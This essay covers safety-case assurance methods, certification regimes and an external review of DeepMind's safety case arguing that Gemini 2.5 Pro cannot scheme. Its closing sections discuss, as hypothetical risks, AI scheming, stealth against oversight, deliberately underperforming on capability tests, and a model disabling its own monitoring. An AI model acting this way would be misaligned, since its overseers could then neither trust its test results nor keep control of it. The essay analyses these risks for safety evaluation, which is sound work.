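It is also unclear how much removing a doubt adds to confidence in the argument. Goodenough and colleagues hold that confidence rises with each doubt removed. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether it rises or merely returns to its level before anyone raised the doubt. The answer probably depends on the reader. A reader who had already allowed for unspecified problems now has one fewer to worry about, but removing the doubt may only restore the earlier confidence of a reader who had never considered the problem.

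### The standard that Assurance 2.0 sets

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, want the justification for using a system to be indefeasible. Assessors must have dealt with objections so thoroughly that they are confident "no credible doubts remain that could change the decision". They look at a safety case from three perspectives:

- **Positive:** Do the evidence and reasoning support the top claim?
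- **Negative:** What doubts has anyone raised, and how did the developer resolve them?
- **Residual:** What doubts remain, and are the risks acceptable?

For example, engineers might design a system to tolerate two faults and have good evidence that no expected mission will produce more. A third fault could still occur, and the safety case should record that someone considered this and accepted it. (Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) list four perspectives, with probability separate from logical soundness.)

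The positive perspective requires claims to guarantee the claim above them, not just make it likely. The limits of one, five and one days add up to seven only if there is no delay between the steps. Barrett and colleagues therefore add "there is no delay" as a separate claim, which reviewers can also attack.

AI systems may be unable to meet this standard. Developers often write a safety case after building the system, and Bloomfield and Rushby say that developers must then discover reasons why the system has the properties they claim. This may be infeasible for AI, because a trained model lacks the kind of structure and design that could supply such reasons. Test results don't explain why the model would keep behaving as it did in the tests.

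### Weighing evidence

Even in a strict argument, somebody has to decide whether the evidence at the bottom is good enough. Bloomfield and colleagues separate what a test measured ("the model failed every task") from the useful claim that the developer wants to draw from it ("the model lacks the capability"). To judge that step, an assessor asks whether the result is more likely if the useful claim is true than if it is false. One measure, which comes from the statistician I. J. Good, is

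log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

where E is the evidence, C is the claim, and P(E | C) is the probability of getting that evidence if the claim is true. A large positive value means strong support. Zero means that the evidence is equally likely either way, and a negative value means that it counts against the claim.

Suppose C is "the model lacks the capability" and E is "the model failed every task". In a basic test, a model that has the capability might still fail because of poor prompting. In a better test, the developer first trains the model on similar tasks. The probabilities in the first two rows are invented.

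| | Basic test | Better test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure if the model lacks the capability | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Chance of failure if it has the capability | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Ratio | 2 | 32 |
| Good's measure (logarithm to base 10) | 0.30 | 1.51 |
| Confidence in C for someone who began at 50% | 67% | 97% |

Someone who was already 95% sure of C would also reach 97% after the basic test. So high final confidence doesn't show that the evidence was strong, because the person may have had most of that confidence before the test. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends measures of this kind to counter confirmation bias. An author who wants to believe C will notice that the failures fit it, but may not ask how often a capable model would fail too.

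A second piece of evidence helps most if it would be unlikely were the claim false. Repeating the basic test adds little, because a model that failed through poor prompting will probably fail again for the same reason. A study of what skilled people can achieve with the model could add much more.

Assessors can use rough labels such as "low" and "high" instead of numbers. Either way, the hard part is estimating how often a capable model would fail the test. A developer could estimate this roughly by training a copy of the model to have the capability and hide it, then counting how often the test misses it. Barrett and colleagues point out that Assurance 2.0 sets no threshold for sufficient evidence, so practitioners have to choose one for each system.

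### Rounds of challenge

Barrett and colleagues propose searching for defeaters in stages. The developer first assembles a team with varied backgrounds, including, for the cyber argument, security specialists, safety engineers and AI experts. Three rounds follow:

1. The team attacks its own argument in regular sessions. One technique is the pre-mortem, in which people imagine that the safety case has failed and ask what the most likely reason was.
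2. Experts from elsewhere in the company, who had no part in writing the case, look for further defeaters.
3. Outsiders such as testing organisations, government agencies or independent researchers do the same.

The team revises the case after each round, so the outsiders don't spend time on faults its authors could have found. A checklist covers fallacies, future uncertainty, missing interactions and cognitive biases. In one of its examples, an author notices that "uplift" has a stricter meaning near the top of the argument than lower down. In another, the author realises the test task was unusually difficult and replaces it with an easier one.

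The evidence for outside review is thin. Barrett and colleagues cite an external review of a missile defence system which found that the system could launch by accident. A participant partly credited this finding to the reviewers' lack of any strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe. One success doesn't show how often such reviews find nothing or miss something.

Several rounds can produce more defeaters than a team can investigate at once. Barrett and colleagues would start with those that threaten the argument's logic, then take those that would force the widest changes, since such changes can make other work obsolete. They rank the rest with a score:

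(probability that the defeater is sustained + gain in confidence if it is refuted) ÷ effort

Each term can also have a weight. An example with hypothetical inputs compares the doubt about hidden attacks with a doubt about whether executives would follow the shutdown plan under pressure.

| Doubt | Probability | Gain | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks may stay hidden for weeks | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
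| Executives may not follow the shutdown plan | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The team would investigate hidden attacks first. But with equal weights, the gain in confidence hardly affects the score. If the gain were zero, hidden attacks would still score 1.25 and come first, so a team could spend time on a doubt that makes no difference to the top claim. Barrett and colleagues recommend testing how sensitive the ranking is to the weights. Multiplying the probability by the damage the defeater would do if sustained might be better than adding two such different quantities. The ranking only sets the order of investigation, because Assurance 2.0 requires the team to resolve every defeater eventually.

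### Why 95% confidence needs 99.3% in each part

Barrett and colleagues use two methods from Assurance 2.0 to calculate confidence in the seven-day claim from seven parts. These are the three time limits, a claim for each limit that its evidence is relevant and representative, and the claim that there is no delay between steps.

The sum-of-doubts method defines doubt as one minus confidence. The argument fails if at least one part is false, and the chance of that can't exceed the sum of the seven doubts. For 95% confidence, the doubts may add up to at most 0.05. If each part has an equal share, the confidence p required in each is

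p = 1 − 0.05/7 ≈ 0.9929

The product method multiplies the seven confidences together. If they are all equal,

p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.9927

Both answers round to 99.3%. Both methods assume that the seven parts together guarantee the conclusion. The product method also assumes that the parts are independent, so that learning that one is false doesn't change how likely the others are to be false. The sum-of-doubts bound holds however the doubts are related, so Barrett and colleagues are mistaken in saying that it needs independence too. The bound is exact when no two parts can be false together.

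The larger the doubts are, the more it matters how much they overlap. With 95% confidence in each of the seven parts, confidence in all of them together could be as low as 65%, or as high as 95% if the same circumstances would make every part false. Some overlap is likely here, because the same team and budget may be responsible for monitoring, revision and shutdown.

These figures also measure confidence that every part of the argument is true, which can be lower than confidence in its conclusion. If detection took two days but revising the safety case took only three, the system would still be offline within seven days, even though the claim about detection time would be false.

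The methods soon stop being informative when the parts are less certain. In another example, Barrett and colleagues give the seven parts confidences between 0.6 and 0.9. The doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts method gives a minimum confidence of −0.5, which they round up to zero. The product method gives about 0.17.

### The dispute over numbers

Graydon and Holloway studied methods for quantifying confidence and concluded that they need further validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. Barrett and colleagues report that Graydon and Holloway found that proponents usually illustrate their methods with examples instead of testing them in experiments or against historical cases, and that some of the methods can produce implausible results. In interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had negative views of quantitative methods and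 only one had a positive view.

Bloomfield and Rushby expect their method to escape this criticism because they calculate probabilities only for arguments that assessors have already judged sound, and the calculation is conservative. The first reason has some merit, since multiplying probabilities through a fallacious argument is worthless. But neither reason provides the missing validation, because the calculation still starts from probabilities that are judgements, whether by experts or, as in one of Barrett and colleagues' experiments, by language models.

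The method can also lower the calculated confidence when an argument improves, for example when an author makes a hidden assumption explicit and is 98% sure of it. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors correct for this by adjusting the figures by hand, which makes the result more subjective.

They recommend using the final number mainly to compare versions of an argument or to see where more work would help, and mainly for less critical systems. This seems right. A developer can learn from the calculation that monitoring is the weakest part of the seven-day claim without believing that confidence in the whole claim is exactly 17%.

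*Certus* (2025) presents a language in which authors describe confidence with fuzzy sets, where membership is a matter of degree, instead of single numbers. They can describe their confidence in a defeater the same way, so a doubt can lower confidence in a claim by a little or a lot. The software checks the author's formulas against 12 rules for handling defeaters before it calculates anything. This prevents some mistakes in the calculation, but the author still has to judge how credible each doubt is.

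### When a review may stop

A reviewer can always think of another doubt. Goodenough and colleagues accept this and stop when a claim is so obvious that no further doubt about it is credible. Bloomfield and colleagues call a case "closed" when it is complete and every doubt has been refuted, dealt with by a change, or accepted as a residual risk. A program can check most of these conditions, but not whether the case is indefeasible, because someone has to judge which doubts are credible and which could change the decision.

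Closing a case is necessary but proves little by itself, since a case that nobody has challenged also has no open doubts. Under a better rule, reviewers would also consider how the search for doubts went. If the last round of outside challenge forced a major change, the review should continue. If new challengers with enough time and access found nothing that affected the decision, there is a better reason to stop.

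Comparing the lists of two challengers who work separately can also give a rough estimate of how many doubts both have missed. Suppose A records 12 doubts, B records 10, and six are on both lists. B found half of A's doubts. If B also found about half of all doubts, the total is about 20. The two lists contain 16 different doubts, so about four are missing. This assumes that A and B search independently and that every doubt is equally easy to find. In practice, challengers tend to miss the same difficult doubts, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate is therefore more useful for showing that a review should continue than for showing that it can end.

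A review can also end in failure. If a serious doubt remains and the developer can neither fix the system nor justify the risk, the safety case hasn't established its top claim, however many other doubts the developer has removed. If a deadline ends the review before it is clear whether the open doubts can be resolved, they should count against release.

Bloomfield and Rushby want evaluators to finish with a "sentencing statement" that sets out their understanding of the system, their assessment of the case and their decision. In Barrett and colleagues' version, evaluators also say which doubts they explored and what evidence could prove the claim wrong. For the seven-day claim, this would include a novel attack that the monitors took more than a week to detect. If that happened after release, the developer would have to reopen the case.

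## Challenge and reply in the certification of software

Before an aircraft or a weapon system enters service, somebody has to approve its software. The developer may have to meet a fixed list of objectives, or may have to argue that the system is safe. This requirement determines what a reviewer can object to.

### Approval by objectives and approval by argument

DO-178C is the set of guidelines for software on commercial aircraft. It contains 71 objectives for the most critical software (Rushby, 2015, *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*).

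One group of objectives covers the step from the system requirements to the high-level software requirements. Rushby takes the underlying claim to be that the software requirements correctly represent the system requirements. Two parts of the argument are easy to reconstruct. The software requirements must include everything the system requirements call for, and they must add nothing else. The guidelines don't explicitly explain what the group's other five objectives contribute, such as the objective that the software requirements be verifiable. Rushby suggests that some of these five are there to increase confidence in the checks on the first two.

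A reviewer can therefore object that a developer has missed an objective, but has no stated argument to challenge if they doubt that all 71 together are enough. Rushby believes that an argument must have informed the committee that wrote the guidelines. If so, any debate about it took place in the committee and not in the review of a particular aircraft. Developers may use alternative methods if they explain why these would still satisfy the objectives, which is difficult when the guidelines give no explicit reasons for the standard methods.

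DO-178C has a good record. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious aircraft incident to faulty software, although they had traced some to faulty requirements, which DO-178C doesn't cover. He thinks it is unclear how relevant this record is to new kinds of system, and frontier AI is a very new kind.

The UK Ministry of Defence takes the other approach in Defence Standard 00-56, which covers the equipment and services it buys. According to Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, the third issue, released in January 2005, moved away from mandating specific processes and instead required suppliers to justify their systems with explicit arguments. Under the fourth issue, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), the contractor must argue that the evidence is sufficient to show that the system is safe. A reviewer can read and challenge this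 argument, which DO-178C leaves unstated. Weaver, Despotou and colleagues point out in *Combining Software Evidence* that without an argument, a reader may be unable to tell whether or how the evidence meets the safety objectives.

The two regimes are less different than this suggests. 00-56 also has many fixed requirements, including a safety management plan, a hazard log and a safety committee. The regimes also approve different things, since DO-178C is about whether software correctly implements its requirements and 00-56 is about whether a whole system, including its operators and procedures, is safe. Software that correctly implemented a dangerous requirement could therefore be approved under DO-178C but should be rejected under 00-56.

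### The independent safety auditor

In UK defence projects, an independent safety auditor, often called an assessor, plays the challenger. A later edition of 00-56, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), has separate sections on the independence of the contractor's own auditors and on independent safety audit. DO-178C also requires independent review of the most critical software, according to the Safety-Critical Systems Club.

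Hawkins counts a reviewer as independent if they took no active part in developing the safety case, even if they work for the same company. He thinks such reviewers are especially useful for bringing in counter-evidence from elsewhere and noticing unstated assumptions.

Under the 2023 edition, only an "accountable person", not the auditor, can judge whether a risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, which means that reducing it further would cost grossly more than the benefit is worth. On an acquisition project, this person belongs to the ministry. The contractor proposes, the auditor challenges and the ministry decides, so the process is conflict resolution in Prakken's sense. The ministry isn't a neutral judge, though, because it is also the customer and presumably wants the equipment.

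An independent challenger isn't necessarily competent. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins list an imbalance of skills between developers and assessors among the published criticisms of safety case practice. An assessor who understands the system much less well than its developers can spot a claim without evidence, but will probably miss a hazard that the developers also missed.

### Counter-evidence during a system's life

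Counter-evidence is evidence against a claim in the safety case, and much of it appears only once people use the system. The 2007 edition of 00-56 therefore gives the contractor duties that continue after the first version of the case is finished. The contractor must monitor reports of defects, failures, accidents and near misses, and identify and carry out any necessary remedial action. When relevant information turns up, the contractor must also review the hazard analysis and the risk estimates.

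The standard requires the hazard log to stay up to date and the safety case to include the safety committee's key decisions. The safety case must also contain the assumptions, data, judgements and calculations behind each risk estimate, so that someone else could reconstruct the estimate. If an outside party reports a relevant and credible hazard, the contractor must log it and keep that party informed as appropriate. The contractor can't close a hazard outside its control until the Duty Holder, who acts for the ministry, or the hazard's owner confirms that the risk is low enough.

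An AI developer could copy these rules fairly easily. If an outside researcher reported that a model could switch off its own monitoring, the developer would log the report, tell the researcher what happened to it, and let someone outside the product team decide when to close it.

However, monitoring reports only finds what people report. Hawkins recommends that developers decide, while building a system, which observations would undermine its safety case, and build in monitors for them. He also recommends collecting news from suppliers and operators of similar systems. While engineers assess a new challenge, the operator may have to restrict the system or stop using it.

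Some challenges come from changes rather than incidents. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid list new regulations and design changes among these challenges, and say that someone must assess how each one affects the original argument. They say many safety engineers find this difficult. It would be harder still for AI developers, who may release a new version of a model every few months.

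### Kelly's step-by-step review

In 2007, Tim Kelly, one of SARM's designers, published a procedure for reviewing assurance arguments, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club reproduces it in the GSN standard. The last column of the table compares each step with the games described earlier.

| Step | What the reviewer does | Nearest equivalent in a dialogue game |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Comprehension | Identifies the main claims, strategies, assumptions, context and evidence | A question that seeks information |
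| 2. Well-formedness | Looks for circular arguments, unsupported claims and evidence with no clear role | The rules that a referee or a program enforces |
| 3. Expressive sufficiency | Asks for missing explanations and context | A request to clarify, or "why" asked about an inference |
| 4. Criticism and defeat | Judges whether the premises are strong enough to support the conclusion | A challenge or counter-argument |
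| 5. Evidence audit | Checks that the evidence exists, is trustworthy and supports the claims, and considers counter-evidence | None for the checking; counter-evidence leads to a counter-argument |

Later steps take more effort and knowledge of the system, and a reviewer should consider stopping if an early step goes badly. An argument may seem weak at step 4 only because its author explained it poorly, which step 3 would have revealed. SARM has no such order, so a reviewer can attack a claim before finding out what it means.

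At step 4, the reviewer considers six ways that support can fall short. The invented examples apply these to the cyber argument.

| Attribute | Example of a problem |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The conclusion is about all cyberattacks, but the tests included only conventional ones. |
| Dependency | Two sets of tests seem to confirm each other, but both used the same faulty software. |
| Definition | The claim holds only for customers who never connect the model to other programs. |
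| Directness | The evidence is that the testers followed a recognised procedure, not what the model did. |
| Relevance | The results come from an earlier version of the model. |
| Robustness | The model scored one point below the danger threshold, so a small error would change the conclusion. |

Kelly advises reviewers to name the problem. An author can do more with "lack of coverage" than with "insufficient argument".

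In step 5, Kelly's reviewer checks the evidence itself, which players in a dialogue game cannot do because they can use only the premises they already have. If the safety case includes the claim that every hazard in the log is closed, the reviewer opens the log to check. The reviewer also considers how many mistakes the evidence contains, whether competent people produced and checked it, and whether anyone has tested the tools that generated it.

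The search for counter-evidence at this step can produce a rebuttal or an undercutting argument. In Kelly's example of undercutting, an argument concludes that a driver is breaking the speed limit because the vehicle is travelling at 80 mph. The conclusion no longer follows once somebody points out that the road is private. The reviewer has to know about the road to make this objection, which is why Kelly considers this one of the hardest parts of the job.

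None of the five steps covers the author's reply, so the procedure allows an author to thank the reviewer for a comment about coverage and change nothing.

### The Nimrod Review

The best-known example of a safety case that nobody challenged effectively is the one for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the loss of Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan in 2006, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted by Hawkins). He found that it was full of errors, missed the main dangers and was essentially a paperwork exercise. He concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if the safety case had been prepared with proper skill, care and attention.

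Following Kelly's fifth step, an effective challenger might have gone to the hangar, asked the maintenance staff about fuel leaks, and come back with a rebuttal of the "improbable" rating. A reviewer who only read the document would have found a claim with evidence cited for it.

Haddon-Cave wrote that the aims of safety cases were clear but that engineers had little practical guidance on how to construct one. He wanted safety cases to manage risk instead of assuming safety, and he did not conclude that they were a bad idea. But the same facts also support a less favourable conclusion, because the Nimrod had a safety case that was, by his own account, almost worthless as a safety tool.

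### Leveson's objection and Hawkins's reply

Nancy Leveson comes closer to that second conclusion. Hawkins summarises her criticism as three problems: confirmation bias, safety cases that engineers write after finishing the system, and safety cases that exist only as paperwork. Confirmation bias is the most serious because it would affect even conscientious authors.

Habli and colleagues read her as suggesting that safety cases may do harm, even apart from their cost. They accept that the danger of confirmation bias is a credible criticism, but reject the premise that engineers produce safety cases only at the end of development.

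Hawkins replies that authors should search for danger while writing the case, by challenging each layer of the argument. He thinks leaving all challenges to a later reviewer encourages authors to concentrate on the positive side. He raises five challenges to the first layer of his insulin pump argument.

| Challenge | Response |
|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump that the factory makes. | Argue that competent people wrote, checked and managed the document. |
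| Users may modify the pump. | Reject the challenge, because tests show that the pump is tamper-proof. |
| People may not use the pump as the user's guide describes. | Train users, and audit how they use it. |
| The hazard log may be incomplete. | Argue that the search for hazards was rigorous, and collect reports of new ones. |
| Experience with infusion pumps shows that their materials can cause allergic reactions, which the log omits. | Add the hazard to the log and a claim about it to the argument. |

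The last challenge is the most valuable because it revealed an omission. Hawkins describes the immediate response as rebutting the counter-evidence by updating the log. In a dialogue game this would be a concession, since the challenger was right and the developer changed the argument. The record should label it as one, or a later reader might think the developer had shown the objection to be mistaken.

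The fourth challenge is harder to answer. A rigorous process is some reason to think the log is complete, but the team behind the Nimrod safety case could have claimed one too. User reports are better evidence, but they arrive only after people have been exposed to the hazard.

The method makes bias harder to hide but does not remove it. Hawkins tells authors to concentrate on significant challenges and leave out trivial ones, which is sensible, but the same authors decide which challenges are significant. He also wants a record of the challenges and replies to remain available so that reviewers can see what the authors considered.

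Neither side has much data. Hawkins illustrates his method with one simple example and leaves tests on more complex systems and by independent developers for later. Habli and colleagues, including Hawkins, call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. They add that hardly anyone has measured whether other safety activities work either, so the useful question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives.

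### What practitioners say they do

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* gives some idea of normal practice. In this 2024 study, Diemert, Shortt and Weber invited 29 people from their professional networks and interviewed 19 who had worked on real assurance cases. The participants had an average of 16 years' experience in assurance. Nine had worked on assurance cases for cars, and others came from industries including defence, aviation and rail. One interviewer asked everyone the same questions, and two analysts independently labelled the topics in the transcripts, then discussed their disagreements.

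| Method | Participants who reported using it (of 19) |
|---|---|
| Independent or peer review | 19 |
| Defeaters or other counter-arguments | 12 |
| Checklists | 9 |
| Checking each step of the reasoning | 5 |
| Quantitative methods, on a real system | 2 |

All 19 participants used review, but only five described a review in which someone checked whether each set of premises supported its conclusion. They contrasted this with reviews mainly of spelling, grammar or notation. One participant thought people in the field relied too much on peer review.

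Those who had used defeaters generally found them valuable. One said that their organisation first tried the method after writing safety cases for several releases of a product, and that it found about 25 new problems, about 12 of which were not easy to fix. This is a striking result for a product that had been through the process before, but it is one person's recollection and doesn't show what another careful review would have found.

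Participants also described three difficulties with defeaters. They didn't know when to stop looking for them. They could often word the same point as either a defeater or an ordinary claim, so an author could make a case look better tested by rewording it. And they disagreed about whether to leave resolved defeaters in the finished case. Some thought leaving them in increased confidence, while others feared that readers unfamiliar with the method would criticise the case unfairly.

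The study doesn't establish why the other seven participants didn't report using defeaters. The questions were open-ended, so some of the seven may have used them without mentioning it. When the interviewer asked what stops people using confidence methods in general, 13 participants mentioned the extra work, 12 mentioned inadequate guidance and seven mentioned problems with safety culture. Any of these could discourage people from using defeaters, but many of the complaints about guidance concerned quantitative methods.

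The sample is small and came from the researchers' own contacts, so the proportions may not hold for the whole profession. Fourteen participants had used the results of these methods to communicate with managers, customers or other interested people, but only six described using them to support a decision to deploy a system. A challenge that does not affect that decision can improve the document without making anyone safer.

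### Roles and records without the full rules

None of these procedures is a formal dialogue game. 00-56 has a proposer, a challenger and a judge, and its hazard log and safety case partly serve as a commitment store. Kelly's reviewer makes several of the same moves as SARM's. But no rule in either procedure lists the legal replies to a challenge or removes a claim whose author fails to give one. Practitioners who use defeaters make a habit of attacking arguments, but they also lack a full set of rules. Writing about argument schemes in 2011, Yuan and Kelly described dialectical review of safety arguments as work they were proposing. Later tests of SARM's software used set tasks instead of real certifications.

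A customer could add the missing rules through a contract. 00-56 already forbids the contractor and the Duty Holder from unreasonably preventing any agreement that the standard requires, and leaves disputes to the terms of the contract. Those terms could also require the contractor to answer every recorded challenge within 30 days, and stop counting a claim towards approval if a challenge to it goes unanswered.

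## Outside reviews of AI safety cases

A defence supplier answers a safety auditor partly because its customer can refuse the product. Outside reviewers of AI safety cases rarely have that leverage, so their reviews depend heavily on what the developer discloses and whether it replies. Six outsiders reviewed a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025, relying almost entirely on public documents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, see confidential material, ask questions and comment on drafts.

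### DeepMind's claim and its two branches

DeepMind's case is about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with the developer's intentions. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examine it as applied to the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The top claim is that the model, in a particular deployment, could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. Two branches support this claim:

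- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth (the ability to act without its overseers noticing) and basic situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and where it is running, which it can put to use).
- The model lacks top human-level stealth, or it lacks sufficient situational awareness.

DeepMind supports the first branch with published literature and its own analysis of threats. It supports the second with results on proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for the real activity.

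Let H mean that the model could cause severe harm, S that it has the stealth, and A that it has the awareness. The argument is then

H → (S and A)
not S, or not A
therefore not H

This form is valid, so a critic has to attack one of the premises or show that a term changes meaning between them. The first premise rests largely on a comparison with employees. DeepMind reasons that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under comparable oversight would have to be as stealthy as those people to succeed.

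The reviewers call the case unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weaknesses, and this explicitness helped them find so much to criticise.

### How the review worked

Each of the six reviewers gave about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total by the paper's count. Between them they knew about safety assurance, machine learning, AI testing and governance, although some had never worked on a safety case. Stephen Barrett, who led the project, was also first author of the 2025 paper on the cyber argument, and Robin Bloomfield co-created Assurance 2.0, the method the team used. The team had limited contact with DeepMind. Mary Phuong of DeepMind clarified the intended top claim before the project began, and DeepMind could comment on a draft near the end.

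The last column of the table matches each step of the review with the nearest move in SARM.

| Step | What the reviewers did | Nearest move |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Studied safety cases, CAE and Assurance 2.0 | None |
| First reading | Listed their doubts separately | Challenges, not yet delivered |
| Scope | Looked for the decision, harm, system and setting that the case covers | Query: "Please clarify…" |
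| Structure and logic | Went through every element and compared the diagram with the text | Challenge and resolution demand |
| System model | Drew the deployed system themselves | None, since this was the proposer's job |
| Risk pathways | Worked out ways in which severe harm could occur | Preparation for counter-arguments |
| Theory | Searched for counter-examples and read the sources that DeepMind cites | Counter-argument, and challenges to the evidence |
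| Weighing evidence | Judged how strongly the test results support each claim | Challenge to a link |
| Counter-cases | Built three arguments that the case doesn't justify its conclusion | Counter-argument with support of its own |

The paper credits its structured method with revealing important concerns, but its appendix makes this claim hard to judge. Many of the later findings were already on the lists of doubts the reviewers made at the first reading. But the reviewers had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before, so their first reading wasn't a fair test of reading without a method.

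At the end, the team went back to the early lists and found four significant doubts that nobody had developed during the structured work. One was that the case treats scheming as something a model either can or can't do, when the ability might be partial. Another was that DeepMind examined only whether the model could scheme, not whether it was inclined to.

### Loose terms and an oversized claim

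A reviewer can spot an undefined term without confidential data. DeepMind uses the term "severe harm" in its top claim but doesn't specify in the case how much harm counts as severe. Elsewhere, DeepMind describes such harm as significant harm to humanity and leaves it to society to set the threshold. Barrett and colleagues reply that until society has agreed on one, the developer has to say what its own claim covers. Drawing on New York's RAISE Act and a British security agency's scale, they set the threshold at a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

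Other gaps affect how dangerous the deployment could be. The case covers "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android and Search. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether "AI model" means the language model alone or includes the tools, memory and safeguards around it. They drew a system with 11 components, from the person who sets the task to the procedure for handling incidents, and concluded that DeepMind had tested only one of them, the language model.

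DeepMind also extends the safety case to immediate successors within four months but names no measurable condition that would end the case's validity sooner. Its engineers will presumably be trying to improve some of the same capabilities, because a model that understands its situation and plans well is more useful. Normal product development could therefore make the safety case false.

The diagram and the text are also inconsistent. The paper's abstract calls the models "almost certainly incapable", whereas the diagram uses "could not". The text covers severe harm through scheming, but the claim in the diagram covers severe harm from any misalignment. In SARM, a reviewer would make a resolution demand here. Phuong's clarification seems to have partly answered it, since the reviewers understand that DeepMind made the claim broad on purpose, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm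 whether or not the model was scheming.

That answer creates a new difficulty, because if oversight prevents the harm, the case is partly a safeguards argument and DeepMind needs evidence about the safeguards. Some reviewers had noticed this mix of arguments on first reading, but it was one of the four points the team never developed.

The purpose of the case also remained unclear. DeepMind's published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, which suggests it played a role in the release decision, but a later version of the company's safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision, under which DeepMind should have supplied a hazard log, targets for reducing risk and an analysis of how rigorous the case had to be. Omitting these documents is much less of a fault if the case was only research.

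### Whether harm requires both capabilities

The reviewers argue that a model could do severe harm with only one of the two capabilities, which would make the first branch fail. A stealthy model that lacks awareness might get the missing information from people's instructions. A model that has only awareness wouldn't need to hide anything if the people around it were happy with what it was doing.

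The reviewers recommend that DeepMind claim the absence of both capabilities. If severe harm requires at least one of them, then H → (S or A) in the notation above, and the developer has to establish "not S and not A". This is a better argument, but it still fails if some severe harm requires neither capability. The reviewers think ordinary unreliability could cause such harm, which would count against the broad top claim but not against a narrower one about scheming.

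The reviewers also checked whether DeepMind's sources support the premise. DeepMind labels its evidence on situational awareness "expert consensus" and cites two works for the claim that some awareness is necessary. On the reviewers' reading, Ajeya Cotra's 2022 report supports the view that deliberate scheming takes some awareness, but doesn't establish how much. The other work, by Richard Ngo and colleagues, also discusses alignment failures that don't require awareness. DeepMind cites further papers on the level required, but these are mainly about measuring awareness and don't identify how much is dangerous. These checks, which anyone with the papers could have made, are among the most convincing parts of the review.

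The comparison with employees has less support. In its diagram, DeepMind claims that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, and cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence. The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph asserting the point. They add that the comparison also assumes that companies will watch AI systems at least as closely as they watch staff, and that AI systems resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight. DeepMind lists reasons to doubt both assumptions.

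Against the claim about people, the reviewers offer two historical counter-examples.

| Incident | What happened | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | A faulty update to security software crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. | An estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone |
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | Faulty trading code sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. | More than $460 million |

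Neither incident required anyone to deceive an overseer. People with privileged access made a change, and the normal checks didn't stop it.

The second example doesn't meet the reviewers' definition of severe harm, because the loss was less than $500 million. The CrowdStrike example does, and one counter-example is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. DeepMind could reply that it meant deliberate harm, under the oversight that applies to its own staff. This would be a fair clarification, but DeepMind would then have to describe that oversight and show that it works, since there is little reason to expect a check that misses an honest mistake to catch deliberate harm.

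### How far the test results reach

The second branch depends on tests. For each set of tests, the reviewers asked whether the tasks measure the right capability, whether the model really did badly on them, and whether doing badly shows that the model lacks the capability in actual use. They judged each point by comparing likelihoods, as Assurance 2.0 recommends.

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
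|---|---|---|
| The tasks measure the capability. | Moderate support | Weak support |
| The model does badly on the tasks. | Moderate support | Moderate support |
| The model lacks the capability that matters in deployment. | Weak support | Weak support |

DeepMind's conclusion depends on the bottom row, where the support is weak in both columns. The tests still show that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't reliably do the particular things DeepMind asked of it.

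The reviewers count the 11 tests of situational awareness as only about three distinct tests. Nine of the 11 require the model to realise that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file, and the other two each test something different. A model that understands its situation well could also fail all 11 because it gives up easily or handles tools badly. Most of the tests take place in a single session, so they miss any awareness that a model might build up over weeks of use.

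Only two of the five stealth tests provide much support for DeepMind's claim. A third involves a long strategic task, which a model that plans poorly would fail however stealthy it was. Another measures whether the model can influence people's decisions, which involves persuasion as much as stealth.

The team gave these verdicts in words because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlap. The two people who did the weighing said it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that the outputs were "not directly useful". They recommend it only if time permits.

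### Three counter-cases

The reviewers built three counter-cases. A counter-case organises objections into an argument that the safety case fails to justify its conclusion. It doesn't have to show that the system is dangerous. Unlike a list of separate objections, it shows which ones matter to the decision.

The first is that DeepMind's use of its test results is unjustified. It has six parts:

- The model may have underperformed on purpose, and DeepMind took no steps to rule this out.
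- The awareness tests cover too little.
- The stealth tests provide less evidence than their number suggests.
- Tests of outward behaviour can't provide enough assurance about a system that could cause severe harm.
- The tests show whether a model acted on its awareness, and it may have had some without acting on it.
- DeepMind doesn't argue that behavioural tests are a sufficient kind of evidence for a claim like this.

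The reviewers join these six parts with "or", so one strong part is enough, which gives the challenger an advantage. If each part had a 30% chance of succeeding and the parts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. But the parts aren't independent, since the first and the fifth both concern a capable model that didn't show its ability. The strength of the best part is therefore a better guide to the challenge than the number of parts.

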